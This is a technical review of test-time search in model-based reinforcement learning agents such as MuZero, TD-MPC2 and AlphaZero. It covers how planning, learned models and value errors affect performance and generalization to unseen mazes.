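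Minipacman is the task closest to the question of unseen levels. In this experiment, the agent played a newly generated maze in every episode, in both training and testing. The prior alone kept 96.8% of the score. The gain from test-time search was small but consistent, as the worst seed with search scored 304 and the best seed without it scored 302. After training on an unlimited supply of mazes, the prior could evidently handle a new one with almost no help. This result can't be assumed to hold for an agent that has seen only five or ten mazes, a case that Hamrick and colleagues tested separately.

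### Is part of the gap only random action choice?

The agent without test-time search draws its actions at random from the prior's probabilities. The full agent draws from the visit counts, sharpened by a temperature that starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% every 5,000 training steps. By the end of training this schedule gives a temperature of about 0.21 in Atari, 0.13 in Minipacman and 0.05 in Sokoban, and practically zero in the control tasks. At 0.13, an action with twice the visits of its only rival has a probability above 99%. (Go ran on different code, with its own settings.)

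As with the Procgen scores earlier, some of the gap may therefore come from the action rule. This is an inference from the design, since none of the five variants takes the prior's most probable action. Acrobot and Go are also tasks where an occasional random action could do serious damage. If a Go policy has a 2% chance of a losing blunder on each move, it will blunder at least once in 55% of games that last 40 moves. A search that filtered out only those blunders would look very useful, although taking the most probable action would also avoid them.

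The problem is smaller because Hamrick and colleagues define the policy target as the same sharpened distribution. Late in training, the prior therefore learns to imitate nearly deterministic choices and should become sharp itself. It probably stays less sharp than its targets, because a network that can't fit every state exactly spreads some probability over other actions, and stored games include softer targets from earlier in training.

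In the original MuZero paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network on Ms. Pacman with 50 simulations per move, then tested it with different search budgets, including a version that always took the prior's most probable action. Search scored higher than this version throughout training, so lookahead has a benefit in Ms. Pacman that random sampling can't explain. The paper reports the result only as curves, without a figure to compare with the 7.5-point gap that Hamrick and colleagues found in the same game.

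The same paper varied the test-time search budget of fully trained agents in Go and across all 57 Atari games. The Go network had trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move. Its playing strength kept rising as search time grew to ten seconds, and it kept pace with AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules. Every agent in that comparison chose its actions by search, so sampling from the prior can't explain the gain.

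In Atari, where the prior already played well without search, the average score rose only slightly up to about 100 simulations, then leveled off, and declined a little with many more. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model is less accurate in Atari than in Go, which would limit the benefit of a longer search.

Like the five-variant study, these curves show that test-time search matters a lot in Go and a little in most Atari games. They provide no evidence about Acrobot, so how much of its loss comes from sampling is still unknown.

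### How much lookahead the training targets need

If search helps mostly through training, it matters what kind of search training requires. Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree during training to a depth of one, two, three or five steps, or left it unlimited, and tested the resulting priors without search. In most tasks the limit made little difference. Even in Sokoban and Go, priors trained with two-step trees scored reasonably well.

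Deeper trees helped in some tasks. The rank correlation between depth and score was 0.96 in Go, 0.59 in Sokoban, 0.55 in Acrobot and 0.52 in Ms. Pacman. Depth had no detectable effect in Cheetah, Humanoid or Hero. In Minipacman the correlation was −0.88, so deeper trees made the prior worse. This fits the table above, where the Data variant, which uses one-step targets, scored higher in Minipacman than full MuZero. One possible reason is that Minipacman's ghosts move partly at random, but MuZero's model predicts a single future for each action, so a deep branch may depend on ghost positions that never occur.

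A related test kept the tree at full depth but applied the pUCT rule only near the root, sampling from the prior below that. Only Go showed a possible effect, which fell just short of statistical significance. Larger training budgets, by contrast, produced stronger priors in all eight tasks, although in many of them the largest budgets lowered the score again. Two simulations per move were enough to learn Ms. Pacman well. Schrittwieser and colleagues had already trained a Ms. Pacman agent successfully with six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight actions.

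Hamrick and colleagues also checked whether these results depend on MuZero's value-equivalent model. In five tasks, they added a loss that trained the model to reconstruct future observations, then repeated the three variants with full-depth targets. Early learning was faster in every task except Humanoid, but the relative value of the three uses of search barely changed. The exception was the Learn variant in Acrobot, which had earned no reward before and now earned some. Its earlier failure was therefore partly due to the model, and search-collected data may help in that task partly by making up for a poor model.

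Hamrick and colleagues concluded that, in many standard environments, it may make sense to skip search at test time to save computation.

### Later agents with planning switched off

Much of the later evidence comes from TD-MPC2, an algorithm for continuous control. At each decision, it draws 512 sequences of three actions, some from its policy network, and scores each by the predicted rewards plus a value estimate at the end. It then shifts the sampling toward the best sequences, repeats the process about six times, and carries out the first action. Like MuZero, TD-MPC2 learns a model and a value function, but it trains its policy network to choose actions with high estimated value rather than to imitate the planner.

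*Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) compares planning with acting from the policy network alone in TD-MPC2 agents trained for 103 tasks, using the same frozen weights. Without planning, the average return on the DeepMind Control Suite fell from 820 to 560. The success rate fell from 40% to 18% on MyoSuite, which simulates muscles and tendons, but only from 84% to 82% on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. On ManiSkill2, another set of manipulation tasks, it fell from 65% to 48%, but the confidence interval extends more than 50 points on either side.

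These losses are larger than MuZero's typical loss, which may be because of how TD-MPC2 trains. Its planner collects the training data and chooses actions at test time, but it doesn't supply policy targets. With planning off at test time, TD-MPC2 therefore resembles Hamrick and colleagues' Data variant more than Learn+Data.

*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces BMPC, which keeps TD-MPC2's planner and type of model but trains the policy network to match the planner's action distribution, much as MuZero's prior learns from visit counts. Across 28 Control Suite tasks, BMPC's policy network alone performed nearly as well as its planner. TD-MPC2's policy network fell far behind on the hardest bodies, the dog and the humanoid.

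*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) tested both algorithms on 24 tasks, eight from each of three sets, with three seeds. The Meta-World scores are success rates and the others are average returns.

| Tasks | TD-MPC2 with planning | TD-MPC2 policy alone | BMPC with planning | BMPC policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite | 657 | 367 | 711 | 706 |
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
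| HumanoidBench | 761 | 224 | 769 | 428 |

On the Control Suite, the policy that imitates its planner keeps 99% of its score without search, while the policy that does not imitate its planner keeps 56%. BMPC also lost little on six Control Suite tasks with camera images as input. These results support the explanation that a network loses little from dropping search when it was trained to reproduce that search.

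On Meta-World, planning appears to harm BMPC, but the evidence is weak. Each seed either succeeded or failed outright on a task, so the averages correspond to 14 successes in 24 runs with planning and 20 in 24 without it.

HumanoidBench, in which a simulated humanoid robot has to walk, balance and reach, is the clear exception. BMPC's policy network alone achieves only 56% of the planner's score there. One task, Reach, dominates the average because its scores are much higher than the rest, but excluding it raises the figure only to about 65%. In the Maze task, the score falls from 349 with the planner to 121 without it. A policy network trained to imitate the planner therefore can't always replace it at test time, even on the tasks the agent trained on.

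*MODIP* (2026) reports a similar split for a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise. The policy's training data come from a planner that refines its proposals. Planning at test time further improved performance substantially on HalfCheetah and two kitchen-manipulation tasks, but only a little on Walker2d and Hopper, where the policy was already strong.

Imitating the planner appears to help largely through the value function. Wang and colleagues gave TD-MPC2 an extra policy that imitated the planner, but performance did not improve when they used it only to propose action sequences. Training the value function to evaluate this policy did improve performance, because it gave the planner better value estimates at the end of each sequence. The agent keeps this benefit of training with search at test time, whether or not it plans.

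A value function that overestimates can do the opposite. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) proves that, as in the lookahead bound above, planning discounts the value error, here by at least $\gamma^{H-1}$ compared with acting greedily. With three steps and a discount of 0.99, the guaranteed reduction is only 2%, far too little to explain the gaps in TD-MPC2. The paper also points to persistent overestimation, which can leave the policy network weak while the planner still performs well. This is a more plausible cause, because TD-MPC2's policy learns to choose actions whose values are overestimated.

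Imitating the planner after training is a weaker substitute for test-time search. Goh and colleagues trained a small network to copy the finished TD-MPC2 planner, and it scored 623 on the Control Suite, compared with 560 for the original policy and 820 for the planner. When they used the planner on every tenth step, the score rose to 699, and on every second step it reached 813. Searching on only some steps can therefore provide much of the benefit of test-time search.

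The effect of test-time search also depends on the planner. Spieler and Behnke kept the trained networks but replaced the planner with one that starts from five sequences proposed by the policy and adjusts each by following the model's gradients. It uses 15 model evaluations per decision instead of 9,216. The new planner raised the HumanoidBench score from 769 to 874 with BMPC's networks but lowered it from 761 to 379 with TD-MPC2's, probably because a search that stays close to the policy's proposals depends on their quality. A single comparison with planning turned off therefore measures the effect of one planner with one set of networks.

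All of these agents were tested under the conditions they had trained in. Goh and colleagues also tested their frozen agents with noise in the observations and actions, sudden pushes and altered gravity, which moved them into states unlike those in training. On the Control Suite, the planner's score fell by 25%, to 616, and the original policy's by 30%, to 390. The policy kept 63% of the planner's score, compared with 68% before. This drop would fit with planning helping more in unfamiliar states, but each score has a confidence interval of about 100 points on either side, and the planner's lead in points shrank from 260 to 226.

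## Larger budgets, an exact simulator and new mazes

In a second set of experiments, Hamrick and colleagues froze the trained agents and changed only the test-time search. They raised the search budget, replaced the learned model with the real game, and swapped MCTS for a search that ignores the policy prior. They also trained agents on a small number of mazes and tested them on new ones.

The baseline in each task was ordinary MuZero, run from its final checkpoint with the same search budget as in training. Scores are averages over 50 episodes (1,000 in Minipacman and Sokoban), given as percentages of the median baseline score. These experiments did not include Go.

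### More simulations

At the usual budgets, search added 7.4 percentage points across the seven tasks, a little less than in the five-variant comparison, which included Go.

Hamrick and colleagues then tried budgets of up to 625 simulations per decision, which is 12.5 times the usual budget in Atari and the control tasks and 62.5 times that in Minipacman. At 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points below the baseline, a loss more than half as large as the gain from using search at all. Compounding model errors may be a cause, since a larger budget produces longer branches. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that extra computing time may be better used for further training on the data already collected.

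The effect of a larger budget varied by task. In the table below, a rank correlation of 1 means that every increase in the budget raised the score, and −1 means that every increase lowered it. Parentheses mark correlations that are not statistically significant.

| Task | Budget and score, learned model | Budget and score, simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Cheetah | (0.25) | 0.76 |
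| Humanoid | (0.32) | 0.48 |
| Hero | (−0.12) | (0.08) |
| Ms. Pacman | (−0.23) | 0.97 |
| Minipacman | −0.39 | 0.46 |
| Sokoban | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size. They also cover budgets below the usual one, so Acrobot's 0.77 may partly reflect a very small search doing worse than a normal one. With the learned model, Minipacman is the only task where a larger budget significantly lowered the score. Its agents had trained on an unlimited supply of mazes, so a shortage of training mazes can't explain the decline.

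### The real game in place of the learned model

In the simulator column, the search makes no prediction errors, so any remaining mistakes must come from the policy prior, the value function or the limited budget.

The correlations improved in every task, but with 25, 125 or 625 simulations, the simulator raised scores above the baseline by a median of only about 2 points. One reason is that the baselines were already strong. The Sokoban agent solved 96% of its puzzles with the learned model, so better search could have added at most about 4 points, and a gain of 2 would have halved its failures.

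Ms. Pacman is the exception, where the score more than doubled at 625 simulations. Some of this gain comes from information that the agent should not have. After Pacman eats a power pill, the ghosts are edible for a short time. The agent sees only the last four frames, which do not show how much of that time is left. The simulator keeps the exact timer, so searching with it can reveal whether Pacman will catch a ghost before it becomes dangerous again. Hamrick and colleagues warn that the gains may therefore overestimate what a realistic model could achieve.

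A simulator can also reveal the outcomes of chance events before they happen. For example, if it includes the state of Minipacman's random number generator, the search has access to the ghosts' future random moves.

A search can avoid such leaks by redrawing the hidden information before each simulation. Chen, Yu and colleagues (*AlphaDefect*, 2026) did this for Slay the Spire 2, a single-player card game that generates a new run from each seed. Their search follows the game's rules but reshuffles the undrawn cards and resets the random number generator each time, apart from a few known exceptions. They trained the agent with PPO, a model-free algorithm, and tested it on seeds it had not played. Without search, it won between 62% and 77% of runs, depending on the character. On new seeds drawn after all design choices had been made, search raised the win rate by 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points.

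The five-variant study had no agent like this one, which trained without search and then searched at test time. Its prior had never learned from search, yet the gain from searching was still modest. The action rule can't explain the gain, because the agent without search always took its most probable action. However, Chen and colleagues used search only in the hardest fights, and only when the network's most probable action had a probability below 90%. Searching at every decision might have helped more or done harm.

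### Search without the policy prior

Breadth-first search expands every action at the root, then every action one step deeper, and so on. Unlike MCTS, the version that Hamrick and colleagues tested does not use the policy prior. It also backs up the highest value found below each action instead of the average, and picks the action with the highest value instead of the most visits.

Performance collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search, whether the search used the learned model or the simulator. With the simulator, the value function is the only learned component still in use.

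In Sokoban the agent has five actions, so a budget of five simulations expands each action once. With the simulator, this is one-step lookahead with a true model, as in the maze fork.

Each action has only one node below it, so the highest and average values are the same, and the backup rule cannot be the cause. Model error and compounding are also impossible here. The search only uses the value function to pick the best of five neighboring states, and it still did substantially worse than the prior alone.

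Small errors are enough to cause this. Many wrong moves in Sokoban only waste time. If the agent steps off its route and back, it finishes two moves later, which lowers the value of finishing by about 2% at Sokoban's discount of 0.99. Suppose one action is right, each of the other four wastes two moves, and the value function is independently 5% too high or too low in each next state. The search would then choose a wrong action 47% of the time.

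The result is worse if the errors are concentrated in unfamiliar states. Suppose the value is exact after the right action, which the agent has taken many times in training, and equally likely to be 5% too high or too low after each of the other four. In 15 cases out of 16 (94%), at least one of those four values is too high and the search chooses a wrong action, whereas the prior would have repeated the familiar, right one.

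Hamrick and colleagues favor this second explanation, which matches what Hallak and colleagues found in Atari. The collapse alone doesn't prove it, since evenly spread errors would also do a lot of damage.

More direct evidence comes from board games where the true value of each position is known. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe and compared its value function with the correct result in every legal position. The agent played optimally, but its value function still made errors, and these were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited. In many positions, the policy picked the winning move while the value function predicted a loss.

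The value function had a mean squared error of 1.44 on positions where it had to generalize. Results are scored as 1, 0 or −1, so predicting a draw everywhere would have given an error of at most 1. This weakness didn't show during normal play because the search seldom reached those positions.

Grupen and colleagues also made trained agents play the action that their own search rated lowest, which pushed the games into neglected positions. In 4×4 tic-tac-toe, this turned up 10,241 endgame positions with a squared error above 1, and in Connect Four, 52,768. They collected only positions with large errors, so the counts don't measure how common such errors are.

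Breadth-first search also helps explain why a very large MCTS budget can hurt performance. With a fixed depth limit and unlimited simulations, MCTS converges to the breadth-first answer. With a limited budget, its choice falls between that answer and the prior. Raising the budget therefore makes the decision depend less on the prior and more on the value function, including its estimates for actions the agent rarely took.

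### Training on 5, 10 or 100 mazes

In their central experiment, Hamrick and colleagues examined how search affects an agent that has seen too few levels. They trained Minipacman agents on a fixed set of 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them with different search budgets, using either the learned model or the simulator.

A program generated the training mazes on a 15×19 grid. It laid out corridors with Prim's algorithm, which builds a maze by joining one new cell at a time to the part already built. This leaves only one route between any two places, which would make it easy for a ghost to trap the player, so the program then removed walls at random with probability 0.3. Each maze started with four pills and an average of two ghosts, and more ghosts arrived as the player cleared stages. The player, ghosts and pills started in random places in every episode.

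There were two test sets:

- **In-distribution.** The same program generated these mazes. The test drew on everything that it can produce, so a repeat of a training maze was very unlikely.
- **Out-of-distribution.** This was Minipacman's standard maze, made by hand to resemble the one in Ms. Pacman. It is the same size and also has four pills, but it starts with a single ghost and adds one every two stages.

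The two test sets need separate baselines. A MuZero agent trained on unlimited generated mazes scored 320 on such mazes, and one trained on the hand-made maze scored 499 on that maze, probably in part because it faced fewer ghosts. Hamrick and colleagues divided scores on the generated mazes by 320 and scores on the hand-made maze by 499. They published the results as curves, along with statistical tests.

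With the learned model, the score rose very slightly as the search budget increased to 125 simulations, then dropped sharply at larger budgets. This happened on both test sets, and the rank correlation between budget and score was −0.54 on each.

That correlation is negative because performance fell steeply at the largest search budgets, which went up to 3,125 simulations, more than 300 times what the agents had trained with. With a more normal budget of 10 or 50 simulations, an agent's performance would have improved a little or stayed the same.

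Gains were larger with the simulator, with correlations of +0.25 on the generated mazes and +0.33 on the hand-made one. The agents with the fewest training mazes gained most. Scores then leveled off far below the yardstick and began to fall at 3,125 simulations. Since the simulator makes no prediction errors, Hamrick and colleagues attribute this fall to errors in the value function and the prior. They consider it the same effect as the breadth-first collapse, but milder because the prior keeps most of the search on familiar actions.

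By a rough comparison, going from 5 to 100 training mazes accounted for about three times as much of the variation in scores as the whole range of search budgets did, even with an exact simulator. The $F$ statistic, which measures how strongly a factor affects the score, was 661 for the number of training mazes and 204 for the search budget. Each factor has one degree of freedom, so the ratio of the two $F$ values equals the ratio of the variation the factors explain.

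The comparison leaves out the agents' scores on their own training mazes, so it is unclear how much of the drop beyond 125 simulations is specific to new mazes. Some of it probably isn't, because the agents trained on unlimited mazes also did worse with large budgets. A likely reason is that Minipacman's ghosts move randomly, which a model that predicts a single future can't capture. If the simulator reveals these random moves, that would inflate its advantage. The out-of-distribution result also comes from only one hand-made layout.

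*Equivariant MuZero* (Deac, Weber and Papamakarios, 2023) used a similar design but also tested agents on the training mazes. The agents trained on five Minipacman maps of 14×14 cells, then were tested on the same maps with new starting positions, on rotated versions of those maps, and on entirely different maps. Ordinary MuZero scored significantly lower on the rotated and different maps than on the original training maps.

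A rotated maze poses the same problem as the original, and the agent searched before every move, so test-time search with the learned model did not make up for the networks' failure to generalize to rotations. Deac and colleagues did not vary the search at test time, so their results can't show whether it helped a little or not at all.

They solved the rotation problem by changing the networks. In their version of MuZero, rotating the input by 90 degrees rotates the chosen action to match, and they prove that this property holds through the tree search. This agent did as well on rotated maps as on the originals, and it generalized better to different maps. The advantage disappeared when they restored an ordinary encoder but kept the symmetric dynamics function. The differences between agents shrank when every agent trained on at least 20 times as many maps, which fits the strong effect of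 training mazes in the earlier experiment.

### Does search need networks that already generalize?

Hamrick and colleagues draw a dilemma from their maze results. It has three premises:

1. In difficult environments, search is ineffective without a strong value function or policy prior to guide it, even if its model is exact.
2. If the value function and the prior do not generalize to a new level, search will do badly there as well.
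3. If they do generalize, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model at all.

Either way, test-time search would contribute little to generalization. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that finding network designs and abstractions that generalize well may matter at least as much as learning better models. The rotation-proof version of MuZero is an example of such a design.

Their own simulator results only partly support the second premise. The agents trained on five mazes presumably had the networks that generalized worst, yet they gained most from search with an exact model. A network can be wrong about some parts of a new maze and right about others. Minipacman also puts food and ghosts close to the player, so even a short search can find real rewards and dangers, which replace the network's predictions. The low plateau and the decline at 3,125 simulations support a weaker version of the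 premise, in which poor networks limit how much search can help.

The first premise depends on the kind of search the agent uses. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, trained AlphaZero with an exact model on a single 8×8 maze. Two horizontal walls cross the maze, each with one gap. In the hardest tests, the gaps swap sides, so the route the agent learned is blocked at both walls. The network receives only the agent's coordinates, with no information about the walls, so it cannot generalize, and its prior and values still describe the old maze.

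Standard AlphaZero search failed on the swapped mazes, even with relatively large budgets and an exploration constant tuned on the test mazes. It failed because walking into a wall leaves the agent in a position that the network still rates highly. Each bump lowers the estimate only through the discount of 0.95, so halving it takes 14 bumps in a row, and the search uses up its budget at the wall where the gap used to be.

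Tamassia and Böhmer kept the networks but changed the search. The modified search always follows the branch with the highest value and ignores the prior, keeps the useful part of the tree from one move to the next, and cuts off any action that leads back to a position already on the current path. With these changes, the agent solved both swapped mazes, even with a small budget. Cutting off loops was essential. Without it, scores stayed at or near zero at every budget, and a tree of 512 nodes never reached past the obstacle.

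A search with an exact model can therefore succeed on a new maze even when the networks fail completely there. This result depends on the maze being small. An 8×8 grid has at most 64 positions, so a search that never revisits a position along a path soon reaches the goal and finds the real reward. In a much larger maze, the search would more often have to stop early and rely on the value function.

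The third premise holds up well in Minipacman, where search added almost nothing to a prior trained on unlimited mazes. It holds up less well in Sokoban, where search removed most of the prior's remaining failures, and in Slay the Spire, where search with the game's rules still added a few points on unseen seeds. A policy that generalizes can still make mistakes that search corrects, so the model is still somewhat useful, although the gain may not justify the extra computation.

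The loop-blocking search is hard to move to MuZero because it must detect when two positions are identical. This is simple with exact grid coordinates, but nothing in MuZero's training requires the same position to produce the same hidden state when the agent reaches it by two different routes. Tamassia and Böhmer propose treating continuous states as identical when the distance between them is below a threshold, but they did not test this. A learned model might also predict that the agent walks straight through a wall that was not there in training, and the search would then have no loop to block.

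## What MuZero's learned model gets wrong

Replacing the learned model with the real game shows how much the model's errors reduce performance, but not where they occur. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's predictions directly with the environment in three tasks: Cart Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright; Lunar Lander, where it fires engines to land a spacecraft; and the Atari game Breakout.

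He et al. trained 30 agents each for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 for Breakout, saving each agent's weights at several points in training. All three tasks were deterministic and fully observable, which are favorable conditions for MuZero.

### Predicted and real rewards

Take a state $s_t$ and a sequence of $h$ actions. In the real environment, the sequence earns rewards $r_t, r_{t+1}, \dots$, while the learned model predicts rewards $u_t^0, u_t^1, \dots$ for the same actions. The value prediction error is the absolute difference between the two discounted sums:

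$$\left|\,\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_t^k\,\right|$$

To evaluate a policy, He and colleagues average the difference over the sequences the policy would produce before taking the absolute value, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. This measure does not use the value function, so any error comes from the encoder or the dynamics function.

The first test measured the model's errors on the policy that collected the training data, which was the agent's own policy with search. Errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew with every added step. The longest horizons matched the number of steps the model unrolled in training, which was ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout.

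He's doctoral thesis, *Exploring Learned Abstract Models For Efficient Planning and Learning* (2025), includes the same study with some of its numbers in readable form. At the end of training, the ten-step error in Cart Pole was 0.25. The task gives a reward of 1 per step while the pole stays up, so the discounted return over ten steps is about 9.87. The error is about 2.5% of that, which is small, but a value-equivalent model would have no error here.

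### Actions the agent rarely takes

A search has to evaluate actions that the agent would normally avoid. He and colleagues therefore tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other tasks, or 256 sequences per state in each task. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to take them and measured the error for each.

The model's error was larger for less likely action sequences. This held in all three tasks throughout training, and the trend seemed to become clearer over time. He et al. suggest that this is because the agent's behavior becomes more deterministic, so its data cover fewer alternatives. In Cart Pole, the average probability of the top-ranked sequence rose from about 5% early in training to more than 70% at the end.

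Lack of data may not be the only reason the model predicts the outcomes of unlikely actions poorly. Those outcomes can also be harder to predict because they are unusual. In Cart Pole, for example, a model that predicted a reward of 1 at every step would be perfect as long as the agent played well, but it would fail on sequences that drop the pole, which a good agent rarely takes. Either cause impairs search, which relies on these predictions to reject bad actions.

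He et al. also tested each saved model on policies from other points in the same agent's training. If an early model doesn't assign a higher value to a better policy, searching with that model is unlikely to find that policy. The table compares the first and last saved models.

| Task and horizon | Early model, early policy | Early model, final policy | Final model, early policy | Final model, final policy |
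|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, 10 steps | 1.24 | 1.71 | 1.22 | 0.25 |
| Lunar Lander, 10 steps | 17.74 | 20.12 | 10.46 | 8.26 |
| Breakout, 5 steps | 0.084 | 0.097 | 0.316 | 0.288 |
| Cart Pole, 50 steps | 6.36 | 22.66 | 3.72 | 3.77 |
| Lunar Lander, 50 steps | 56.78 | 61.59 | 52.33 | 32.36 |
| Breakout, 50 steps | 1.031 | 1.259 | 2.115 | 2.825 |

The early and final models' predictions start from different states, so errors are comparable only within the same model. The early Cart Pole model's estimate of the final policy's value is off by 22.66 over 50 steps, when a perfect run has a value of about 46.5. The model was trained on data from agents that soon dropped the pole, and it apparently predicts that a skilled agent will too.

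At the shorter horizons, the model was most accurate on the policy from its own point in training in 14 of 15 comparisons (five saved models per task), and the exception was a near tie. He writes that the overall trend stays the same at 50 steps, but at that horizon the pattern holds in only five of the 15 cases. In Breakout, for example, the final model makes smaller errors on the early policy than on its own, probably because weak policies earn few rewards, which leaves less to mispredict. The long-horizon results therefore support the claim about better future policies more than the general claim about unfamiliar ones.

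### Searching with and without the prior

To see how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues ran MCTS with either the learned model or the true one, and with either the learned policy prior or a uniform prior over actions. They call search with the uniform prior "free search".

They also removed the value function, so the search evaluated each new leaf by playing random actions inside the model and adding up the predicted rewards, a traditional method in MCTS. They limited the planning horizon to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. The results with the learned model were as follows.

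| Task | Free search | Search guided by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | works to some degree after some training, far below free search with the true model | beats the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | fails completely | beats the prior alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | fails completely | improves with more simulations but never beats the prior alone |

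Even where guided search with the learned model beat the prior, the gain was much smaller than with the true model. Both searches used the same prior and random rollouts, so the difference must come from the learned model's errors.

In Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, breadth-first search without the policy prior also failed, even with an exact simulator, so the value function was at fault there. Jinke He and colleagues removed the value function, and search without the prior still failed. Either the value function or the learned model can therefore mislead a search that the prior doesn't guide.

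Free search is a hard test of the model. In Lunar Lander, the model may have to predict 128 steps ahead after training on ten, and random rollouts consist largely of unlikely actions, for which its predictions are least accurate. When the value function replaced the rollouts, search did substantially better than sampling from the prior in all three tasks, including Breakout. The failure of free search therefore shows that the model can't replace a simulator for open-ended planning, not that MuZero's usual search is useless.

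### The policy prior as a restraint

If the prior only reduced the number of simulations needed, a larger budget should make up for its absence. With the true model, the gap between search with the prior and search without it did shrink quickly as the budget grew. With the learned model, the gap was larger, except in Breakout, and didn't appear to shrink quickly.

He et al. conclude that the prior also keeps the search where the model is accurate. They tested this only in Cart Pole, early in training (after 2,000 steps), by recording the sequences that the search simulated with the learned prior and with a uniform prior. The search with the learned prior stayed closer to that prior's probabilities and had a lower value prediction error. The reduction in error was moderate, with both values between about 2 and 3.5.

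The effect arises because the prior and the model learn from the same play. Actions that the agent often took tend to get a high prior, and the model was trained on many examples of their consequences. The prior is therefore a rough measure of the model's reliability, although no term in MuZero's loss trains it to be one.

Other planners deliberately restrict their search. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a planner that improves a finished policy at deployment. It samples action sequences around the policy's choice, because implausible actions take the model away from its training data and produce errors that the planner can exploit. This reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead add a training term to TD-MPC2 that keeps the learned policy close to the planner that generates the data, so that value learning relies less on unfamiliar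 actions. Their agent outperformed TD-MPC2 by large margins, particularly on humanoid bodies with 61 degrees of freedom.

Spieler and Behnke restrain their planner without relying on the prior. At every step, the planner takes several value estimates for the predicted state, multiplies their mean by their standard deviation, and subtracts 1% of the product from the sequence's score. This makes it less likely to choose sequences on which the estimates disagree.

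### What this could mean on a new level

The experiments by He and colleagues used Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout, which have no held-out levels. They varied the policy but not the level, so any conclusion about new mazes is an inference.

In a maze the agent has never seen, neither the prior nor the model has learned from the layout. The prior may confidently favor a corridor where the model's predictions are wrong, in which case it no longer keeps the search where the model is reliable. At the fork described earlier, the search needed a large budget or a flatter prior to find the correct corridor. With a learned model, either change would send more simulations to actions whose consequences the model may predict badly. Correcting the prior and avoiding model errors could therefore require opposite changes to the search.

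Training on many levels might reduce this conflict. An agent in Cart Pole learns to avoid the same mistakes every time, so its data contain few examples of them. In mazes, a left turn can be wrong in one layout and right in another, so an agent trained on hundreds of layouts will have made many left turns. The rules for walls are also the same in every maze. The model's errors on an unlikely turn could therefore be smaller than He and colleagues' results suggest. Their measurement would also work on held-out levels. An experimenter could rank every short action sequence in a new maze and compare its predicted rewards with the real ones.

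Spieler and Behnke penalize disagreement between value estimates. This disagreement might also help identify unfamiliar corridors that the prior wrongly favors, but this too is unproven because they tested their method on the tasks their agents had trained on.

### Turning hidden states back into pictures

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) investigated why MuZero plays well despite an inaccurate model. They trained one agent each for 9×9 Go, Gomoku (a five-in-a-row board game), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

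Each agent had an added decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into an observation. Training penalized the difference between the decoded observation and the real one. For the Atari games, a further loss pulled each predicted hidden state toward the encoder's hidden state for the observation that followed. These agents therefore had more help in learning the dynamics than ordinary MuZero. They didn't play consistently better or worse with a decoder. Their average score was lower in Breakout (359 versus 383) and higher in Ms. Pacman (4,529 versus 3,733).

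To inspect the model, Guei and colleagues encoded a real observation, unrolled the dynamics function along the actions the agent actually took, and decoded the result. In the board games, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few steps but were blurred after 20. The decoded Atari images deteriorated sooner, especially small moving objects such as the ghosts and the ball.

When Guei and colleagues unrolled the model all the way from the first move, the decoded board games still matched actual play. The decoded Atari games diverged from actual play unless the model unrolled only five steps at a time, as it had in training.

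However, a blurred reconstruction is weak evidence about planning. In Breakout, the decoder omits the ball even before the model has unrolled. An agent that scores 359 must track the ball's rough position, so the hidden state presumably contains information that the decoder doesn't reconstruct. The same caution applies to blurred reconstructions in the Procgen games Chaser and Climber.

Guei and colleagues also measured errors in the predicted policies and values, using 500 recent games and 500 from the start of training. Errors were generally larger on the early games, which are out-of-distribution for the final network because they contain positions that a skilled agent rarely reaches. These games are the closest either study comes to testing an unseen level, although the agent trained on the same rules and artwork.

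Decoding the nodes of a search tree in Gomoku revealed positions that can't occur in a real game. Some came from placing a stone on an occupied point, others from playing on after a win. MuZero checks the rules only at the root, so illegal moves can enter the tree below it. The decoded boards were blurred, but the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. In a maze, the comparable error would be a step through a wall, which can lead to a position with a quite different value, so the Gomoku result is weak evidence that value estimates would stay accurate there.

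### When averaging many predictions helps

Guei and colleagues estimated how much MCTS gains from averaging over many simulations. They took $N$ consecutive positions from a recorded game and averaged their values twice, once with the encoder reading each real position and once with the dynamics function predicting the positions by unrolling. The difference between the two averages shows how much error the unrolling adds.

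In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 positions made this difference much smaller, probably because overestimates and underestimates canceled. Gomoku showed a similar trend, with the error leveling off at about 0.2. In Pong, averaging had no significant effect. Guei and colleagues infer that the errors in Pong are consistently in one direction but stay within limits.

They connect this to the theory of UCT, an older tree search that uses no policy prior. Suppose action $i$ has a true value $\mu_i$ and each simulation returns $\mu_i + \delta_{i,t}$, where $\delta_{i,t}$ is the prediction error. After $n_i$ simulations, the average is

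$$\bar X_i = \mu_i + \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\delta_{i,t}$$

UCT still converges to the best action if the average prediction error goes to zero as the number of simulations grows. Individual predictions may get worse with depth, as long as their errors cancel.

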